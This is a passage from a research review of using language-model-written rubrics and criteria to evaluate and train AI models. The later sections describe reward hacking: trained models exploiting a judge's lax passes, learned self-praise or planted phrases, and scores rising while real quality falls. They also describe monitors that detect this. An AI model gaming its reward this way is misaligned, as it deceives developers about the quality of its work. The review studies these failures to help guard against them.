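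Newer tools let people revise their criteria as they use them. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface in which people write a rubric, have a language model apply it to a text, and then revise the rubric. Six people who tried the whole process averaged 1.9 rounds of revision. One of them noticed that the score for organisation also covered grammar, and wanted to narrow the criterion to structure.

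In a separate experiment, 36 people, nearly all students, designed rubrics from scratch for advertising copy and student speeches. Rubrics made with the full interface averaged 86.3 out of 100, compared with 79.7 when people saw scores on a fixed rubric without explanations and 78.4 when they saw only an overall score and general comments. But a language model gave these scores, using the same standards for a good rubric that the interface had used to give feedback. A second method, which also used a language model but not those standards, favoured the full interface too, with averages of 83.1, 77.4 and 76.8 in the same order. Human experts checked the model's scores for essays but not for rubrics.

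The interface can also suggest criteria, write their descriptions and replace a whole rubric with a model-written version with one click. The higher scores could therefore mean that the rubrics became more like what a language model would write. Bai and colleagues could test this by having participants choose between pairs of texts unaided, then checking which rubrics predict those choices best.

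### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report why they chose something. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings and picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When they explained their choices, nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences between the stockings that didn't exist.

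Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices largely with shared ideas about what counts as a plausible reason. Language models have learned the same ideas from human writing. Explanations from raters and models may therefore both cite an answer's clarity and detail, and both omit the effect of its position on the right. In that case, asking raters for their reasons would not fill the gaps in the model's list of attributes, but analysing their choices might.

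In the original choice blindness experiment, people chose between two photographs of faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they explained in detail why they had picked a face they had actually rejected.

Wu repeated this with 50 people who compared chatbot responses. On a fifth of the trials, the page where they explained their choice showed the response they had rejected. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. When the page instead showed a response claiming that Lucifer is itself a planet, the participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

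People can evidently give a convincing reason for a choice they didn't make, but this doesn't mean that 91% of ordinary explanations are false. The participants couldn't see the two responses side by side when they wrote. Many of the pairs were also probably close, since the participants agreed with the dataset's recorded choices only 56.1% of the time. Some of their explanations fitted the response they had really chosen, as if they partly remembered it.

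Developers can still use the attributes from this example. "Specific" and "accurate" are sensible attributes, even though the participant applied them to an inaccurate answer. The connection between a stated reason and a choice is unreliable, but developers don't need it if they estimate each attribute's weight from the choices themselves. Written reasons are therefore better for proposing attributes than for deciding how much each one matters.

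Language models don't reliably correct false claims about their own choices either. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5% of the time when their original reasoning was still in the conversation. Removing that reasoning raised DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Records of how people read could partially check their reasons. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) estimated which words annotators looked at while they compared responses. One annotator focused heavily on an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, then chose the response that contained it. This shows that the annotator noticed the remark, but not whether they liked it or chose the response despite it.

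People also misjudge attributes. Tom Hosking and colleagues reported in 2023 that raters perceived fewer factual errors in assertively worded answers. Raters who rank accuracy first could therefore still reward a confident falsehood. If developers fit weights to those choices, the weight on accuracy will be too low.

The people who supply attributes are often unrepresentative. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, and the raters of research reports all had at least a master's degree. Such groups may not think to ask for simple wording or explanations of basic terms. Differences between countries add to the problem.

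### A comparison still to be made

No published study appears to have compared attributes from raters with attributes from a language model on the same preference data, measuring what each set adds and how well each predicts new choices. Movva and colleagues came closest, using the Community Alignment dataset, but they used raters' explanations only to check their own features, not to build a separate list of attributes.

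Community Alignment has most of what such a study needs. It has more than 200,000 comparisons, so the 44% that come with an explanation amount to at least 88,000. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) has already applied Wojtowicz and colleagues' method to the dataset, with 15 readable dimensions and 2,387 raters who had each made at least 20 choices. A comparison could then work as follows:

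1. Researchers divide the prompts into three sets, for writing the lists, fitting the weights and testing the predictions.
2. From the first set, people condense the raters' explanations into a list of 15 attributes, R. A language model sees the same responses and choices without the explanations and writes its own list of 15, M. It then writes 15 more, M′.
3. The same scorer applies every attribute, and a regression fits the weights to the raters' choices in the second set.
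4. People who don't know where each attribute came from count how many in R have no equivalent in M or M′, and the reverse.

The main result would be the difference in accuracy on the third set:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}(M + R) - \text{accuracy}(M + M')$$

The additional model list is necessary because 30 attributes usually predict better than 15, wherever they come from. If Δ is clearly above zero, the raters named something useful that the longer model list lacks. A value near zero would suggest that the raters' list adds nothing beyond what the additional model list adds.

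The test set must be large because the difference may be small. Suppose that exactly one of the two versions is right on 10% of the test comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of Δ is about √(0.10/1,000), or one percentage point, so chance could easily hide a one-point advantage. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 0.3 points.

If raters name an attribute that a language-model scorer can't detect, the scores for it will be mostly noise, and the attribute will seem useless even if it isn't. People should therefore score a sample of the responses too.

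Differences between raters could also hide a useful attribute. If half the raters like informality and half dislike it, its average weight will be close to zero. Movva and colleagues improved their predictions on Community Alignment by giving each rater separate weights on subjective features, so the comparison should include a version that does the same.

Raters who agree completely on the attributes may still choose differently. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), nearly all of the seven people and most of the 21 language models considered response A warmer and more persuasive and response B more direct, and nobody held the opposite view. Yet the models preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3. A majority of one among seven people is weak evidence of a real difference, and response A broke off before the end, which may have counted against it regardless of these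 attributes. But the case illustrates why the study should measure predictions as well as compare lists.

### Combining people's lists with a model's

Developers can also combine the two sources, and the order may matter. If the model goes first, people have something to react to. Six of the nine participants in Shankar and colleagues' study asked GPT-4 for criteria straight away, and a seventh did so after writing one criterion. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggestions, and one said they helped with writer's block. Participants typically deleted a few suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own.

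This satisfaction is hard to interpret. One participant first thought that seven suggestions were too many, then decided that they covered everything. GPT-4's suggestions may have matched what this person wanted, or the person may have stopped looking for anything else. The researchers would have needed a group that wrote complete lists without suggestions to tell which. Some participants who had started with the suggestions regretted it, and one said that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

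*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading a model's arguments for an answer changed how plausible people found that answer, even though all the participants had a university degree. But the participants were rating answers, so the effect on a list of criteria could be larger or smaller.

An older result suggests that a model's suggestions can also broaden people's thinking. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), people gave feedback on a model that predicted incomes. Those who saw the model's explanations commented on a wider range of features than those who gave their own reasons directly. The second group mostly mentioned the few most important features. But about 45% of the 258 comments on explanations were too vague to use. The explanations also showed features the model already had, so the result isn't evidence that suggestions help people notice what is missing.

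Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a procedure of this kind with real choices. After each choice, their system showed participants what it had inferred about their preferences, in plain language. In one version, participants could confirm or remove each statement. In another, they could change its strength, for instance from "like" to "indifferent". The system converted these edits into a set of stated weights, $\bar\theta$, and estimated the participant's weights θ by minimising

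$$-\sum_{t}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

Here u_t is the difference between the two options on each dimension, and y_t is 1 if the participant chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The first term fits the choices, the second keeps the weights small, and the third pulls them towards the participant's stated weights. If the choices contain almost no information about a dimension, its estimated weight is μ/(λ+μ) times the stated one. As the choices provide more evidence, they come to influence the estimate more than the stated weight does.

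Using the edits improved predictions of choices the system hadn't been given. This counts against the most pessimistic reading of the research on self-report, because statements unrelated to people's real preferences would not have helped. But participants could edit only the system's statements about its own dimensions, so they could not add anything the language model had failed to name.

Some evidence favors the opposite order, in which people list criteria first and a model extends the list. In both RubricBench and the study of physicians' rubrics, models recovered more of the human criteria when they started from human-written ones. The two participants in Shankar and colleagues' study who graded outputs before choosing criteria found this very useful, and one discovered rules that weren't in the prompt. But no experiment described here randomly assigned people to one order or the other.

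Separate lists also let developers estimate how much both have missed. Ecologists use a similar method to count animals that they can't all catch. If people name n₁ attributes, a model names n₂, and m appear on both lists, an estimate of the total number is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose people name 20 attributes and a model names 24, with 12 in common. Together they have named 32. The estimated total is 20 × 24 / 12 = 40, so about eight are still missing. This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent. If people and models tend to overlook the same attributes, the true number missing is higher.

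Showing people the model's list beforehand undermines this check. If people still name 20 attributes but now repeat 18 of the model's 24, the estimated total falls to about 27. The combined list of 26 then looks almost complete, even though people have contributed six fewer attributes of their own.

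## Training against criteria that a model wrote

Flaws in a reward matter most when developers use it to select answers or train a model. Enough optimisation leads to overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure levels off or falls.

### Fourteen weights against three billion

The best early evidence suggested that named attributes make overoptimisation less likely. In 2023, Go and colleagues tested this using a "gold" preference model, trained on a large collection of preferences, as a stand-in for the truth. They fitted their compositional models and a standard preference model to the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. A small language model then generated up to 256 answers to each of 100 prompts, and each fitted model picked the best of n. A fitted model's average score for its picks has to rise as n grows, so the test is whether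 the gold model's average score for them rises too. The table gives the rank correlation between the two averages as n increases.

| Fitted model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional, scored by GPT-3.5 | 0.997 | 0.981 |
| Compositional, scored by Flan-T5 | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| Standard | 0.665 | 0.057 |

The GPT-3.5 version was tested under less selection pressure, because its cost limited selection to n = 16 answers. A common measure of how far selection moves from the original model's answers is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 for 16 answers and 4.5 for 256. The Flan-T5 version is better evidence because it was tested under the same pressure as the standard model.

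A standard model adjusts about 3 billion parameters and can learn quirks of its training data, while a compositional model adjusts only fourteen weights and is less likely to fit noise in the choices. Go and colleagues also fitted each kind of model twice, on separate halves of the data. The two compositional models scored the selected answers much more alike than the two standard ones did. However, both compositional models used the same scorer. Having few weights does not protect against the scorer's errors, and comparing the two models would not reveal them, because they would affect both.

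The gold model might also miss those blind spots, because it too was a learned reward model. Go and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that Claude 2, rather than people, judged the final quality. Since people had named the attributes, the result supports letting a language model score them but is little evidence about letting one propose them.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used criteria written by language models for training rather than selection. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical prompts. For each prompt, a stronger language model wrote a rubric after seeing a reference answer. Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers, GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubric, and the training algorithm made the above-average ones more likely.

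The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a model trained on GPT-4o-mini's overall ratings from 1 to 10. After similar training on science prompts, the gain was up to 7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. GPQA is scored with an answer key, so a judge model's preferences can't explain this gain. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

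Because HealthBench comes with criteria written by physicians, the researchers could also compare rewards that differed in who wrote the rubric. They trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others, always using the physicians' criteria for the test.

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
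| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the model's unaided rubrics scored eight points higher than training with overall ratings and about three points lower than training with the physicians' rubrics. *Judging the Judges*, which used a HealthBench test of the same size, estimates the error at about two points either way, so the order of the last two rows could be due to chance. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the score was 34.2%, almost the same as with the physicians' rubrics. These gaps are far smaller than the 27-point gap in RubricBench, which measured judges' accuracy on deliberately hard pairs.

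Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance matters, and they use reference answers as a proxy for it. But some rubrics depend on the reference answer more than others. In one published science example, the reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the rubric's seven criteria checks this, and it carries about a fifth of the weight. Another requires an explanation of how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word comes from the question and is apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", but no criterion rewards an answer for pointing that out.

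GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so a style that it wrongly passes would raise a model's scores in both training and testing. This matters less when comparing physician-written rubrics with model-written ones, because GPT-4o-mini scored the answers in both cases.

### Rising reward, level quality

Three of the same researchers later examined what such gains consist of. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubrics from RubricHub, an automatically generated collection. To approximate an accurate scorer's reward, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same answers with the same rubrics. Each agreed with human graders about as well as human graders do with one another, but the researchers don't treat the panel's scores as ground truth.

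One version used GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Before training, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. During training, its reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off. The researchers then looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous checkpoint, and calculated

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly met criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly met criteria}}$$

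The rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on science prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, a more expensive scorer that agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards.

Some of the rise may come from a drop in real improvements. Suppose 60 criteria flip to "met" by mistake between any two checkpoints. If the model also makes 100 real improvements, the rate is 38%. If it makes only 30, the rate is 67%, though it exploits the scorer no more than before. But this wouldn't explain why GPT-4o-mini's reward kept climbing. HealthBench scores in that run also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while the run with the stronger scorer was still improving at the end.

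GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect passes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the two models made much the same kinds of mistakes. Both passed answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required claim. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that these are general weaknesses of checking answers against rubrics rather than of one model. GPT-5.4 described the errors before the researchers grouped them, which may have made them look more alike. Still, switching to a better scorer will probably reduce the number of mistakes without necessarily changing their kinds.

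### A better scorer with an incomplete list

Even accurate scoring doesn't help with qualities that the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

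This is what one would expect from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, since the listed qualities improved at the expense of the others. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent, compared with 22.5% in the physicians' HealthBench criteria. The prompts differ, so authorship may not explain the whole gap, and the physicians' criteria also favor inclusion. Anyone would find it easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong.

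Gunjal and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when removing every model-written criterion about pitfalls left their model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suggest that a useful pitfall criterion has to target the ways the trained model will fail, and that predicting those often takes human intuition and expertise.

No humans compared these answers, the researchers trained each version only once, and the analysis linking the missing penalties to the decline is correlational. Still, language-model judges are known to favour long answers, and the panel preferred the original model's shorter ones, so length bias can't explain that preference.

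Adding up points can make an omission worse. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that a weighted sum lets easy criteria compensate for a critical one. An answer that fails a safety check worth 5 points can more than make up for it with three details worth 2 points each. One alternative is to group criteria so that an answer earns the group's points only if it meets all of them. This prevents compensation within a group but doesn't account for a quality that no criterion mentions.

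Developers can fix an omission once they notice it. In *Judging the Judges*, training against GPT-4o-mini lengthened the average answer from 1,610 to 3,869 characters. With an explicit length penalty, the average was 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score was slightly higher, at 0.314 compared with 0.296 without the penalty.

### Which biases a model finds first

Researchers can seldom tell which of a judge's many biases a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to a judge:

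$$r_{\text{training}} = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The clean reward is an ordinary rubric score from Qwen3.5-27B, and b is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise and a particular format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench.

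In six of the eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its clean reward levelled off or fell. In the other two, it never found the bias, probably because the feature was rare in its answers. The researchers calculated an odds ratio for the six runs from the first 60 training steps. A ratio above 1 means answers with the feature were more likely to succeed at the task.

| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation appeared |
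|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |

The model generally found a bias sooner when the feature correlated with good answers, presumably because training reinforced both at once. There were only six runs, but the pattern fits the earlier example of detail and candour, in which a high correlation made an omission harder to detect and more rewarding to exploit. How fast exploitation spread depended instead on how easily the model could produce the feature. Qwen3-4B produced the required format only 66% of the time when told to, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and format was the only bias that spread slowly.

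Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training on the clean reward raised it to 47.4. The model scored 44.4 with the bonus for particular words and 43.2 with the bonus for blessing phrases, so training still helped a little in those cases.

Scores from a second judge did not always reveal the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on instructions with the self-praise bonus, its score on a test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, it scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 after clean training. They suspect that the exploited patterns also raise scores from that judge.

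The experiment shows how a model discovers one known bias, but it can't establish how many unknown biases a real judge has. The clean reward still contains all of Qwen3.5-27B's ordinary biases.

### Noticing the problem during training

The simplest warning sign is the training judge's scores rising relative to a stronger judge's, which probably means the model is learning to cater to the training judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this every 20 training steps by rescoring the model's answers to unfamiliar prompts with a stronger judge from another model family. The paper calls the stronger judge its best available estimate of quality and "not ground truth".

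Wang and colleagues tested a language-model agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with late ones. It saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the injected bias. The best version dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. A monitor that looked at each step separately missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

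Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no judge at all. They put the rubric into the trained model's prompt, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how probable those answers were without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\big]$$

Here π is the trained model, and the log-probabilities are averages per token. A Δ near zero means the model already writes much as it would if given the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, Δ stopped improving midway through training, while GPT-4o-mini's own reward showed no sign that training should stop. Δ measures how well a model has learned its rubric, so it cannot detect whether the rubric omits something important.

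### Repairing a rubric before training

Developers can also look for the gaps in advance. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same idea as *Rubricon*, but asks a language model for an answer that passes every criterion but has a serious defect. In the paper's example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the capital. If another model confirms the defect, a third rewrites the rubric. The new version is kept only if the bad answer now scores lower and a reviewing model finds that the rubric still keeps the valid criteria. This process repeats for up to seven rounds.

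On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics identified the answer recorded as better 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the gain came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects without writing an answer, which means most of the gain depended on having a bad answer to work from.

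In Yang and colleagues' tests, even the unrepaired rubrics reached 90% on safety pairs, while model-written rubrics in RubricBench reached at most 39%. Unlike Yang and colleagues, RubricBench selected pairs for difficulty, so its safety results may not describe ordinary cases.

The researchers then trained three small models with the rubrics. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length.

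| Trained model | Before training | Direct rubrics | Repaired rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6% | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9% | 30.2% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 41.7% | 42.4% |

Directly written rubrics helped every model by this measure, which suggests that such criteria can be useful for training. Repair added 6.2, 3.4 and 0.7 points, with the smallest gain for the model that was best to begin with.

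GPT-4.1 was the judge, and GPT-4.1-mini, a closely related model that may share its preferences, checked the criteria. Language models also filled every role in the repair process. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake by the model that confirms defects can end up in the rubric. The process also cannot add anything that this model doesn't classify as a defect.

### What several judges remove

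*Judging the Judges* kept the rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues but trained Qwen3-4B-Base against five different judges in turn. On HealthBench, the model scored 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, so the spread between judges was about half the largest gain from training. Training against GPT-4o-mini produced the highest score. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test, but the rankings were similar when a model from another family graded it.

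Averaging two judges didn't improve on the better one. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave 0.296 alone, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.338, and their average gave 0.307. Excluding the roughly 5% of answers on which the two differed by more than about 1.2 points on a five-point scale raised the score to 0.347. The best result, 0.364, came from combining DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, applying the same filter and giving more weight to the more confident rating.

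The evidence for this result is weaker than it looks. With the first pair of judges, a stricter filter that dropped 14% of answers and a looser one that dropped 2% both did worse than no filter. The researchers also chose the cut-off using 1,000 conversations from the same benchmark they used for the final scores. On GPQA, where they kept separate questions for testing, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

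The filter reduces the effect of any single judge's peculiarities but, as the paper acknowledges, does not remove biases that the judges share. It could also discard cases in which only one judge spots a safety problem.

### Models that grade themselves

In a more circular arrangement, the model being trained scores its own answers. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) uses this method and reports that training took fewer resources and performance on hard tasks improved. It tested the method only on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria, so the model did not decide what counted as a good answer. The paper suggests generating rubrics with language models as a next step, which would remove that outside standard unless developers supplied another.

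Gunjal and colleagues tested nearly the opposite division of labour. A Qwen model the same size as the one in training wrote the rubrics without reference answers, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers. The result was 31.9%, compared with 32.4% using rubrics from OpenAI's o3-mini. The small model's criteria therefore worked almost as well as o3-mini's on this test, but an outside model still applied them.

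Neither experiment had the same model write the criteria, score the answers and learn from the scores. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that improvements under self-graded rubrics may not hold up when a stronger evaluator scores the answers.

### Variety of outputs

Training on any reward tends to narrow what a model writes, because it makes some answers more likely at the expense of others. This is partly the purpose, since training should make bad answers less likely. But training against model-written criteria may also eliminate good answers because of biases in the proposer or scorer.

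Selection alone can turn a scorer's slight preference for one style into near-total dominance of that style. Suppose a model writes half its stories in a plain style and half in an ornate one, and readers as a group like both equally. If the scorer gives every ornate story a slightly higher score and the stories are otherwise equal, the best of 16 will be plain only when all 16 are plain, which happens once in 65,536 tries. If the scorer's small preferences were random instead, each style would still win half the time, so consistency, which is usually desirable in a scorer, makes its preference more damaging here.

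Narrowing also occurs without model-written criteria. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) studies it in training with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check decides whether a solution is valid. It adds that more variety isn't always better, because an unusual solution can pass the check and still be risky or costly. For open-ended tasks, *RISE-RL* (2026) argues that existing methods struggle to preserve variety while improving rubric scores. Its method selectively uses the rubric to guide the model towards criteria it has failed. This increased variety in creative writing by 5.8%. Rubric training therefore doesn't have to reduce variety, but this result doesn't separate the effect of who wrote the criteria from that of the training method.

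Direct evidence on that question still seems to be missing. Researchers could look for it using the models that Gunjal and colleagues trained, one on physicians' rubrics and one on model-written rubrics. They could sample many answers to each prompt from both models and from the original, then have people count the distinct good approaches. If both trained models produced fewer than the original, that would suggest that training in general reduces the number. A larger drop under the model-written rubrics would suggest that the criteria contribute to the loss.
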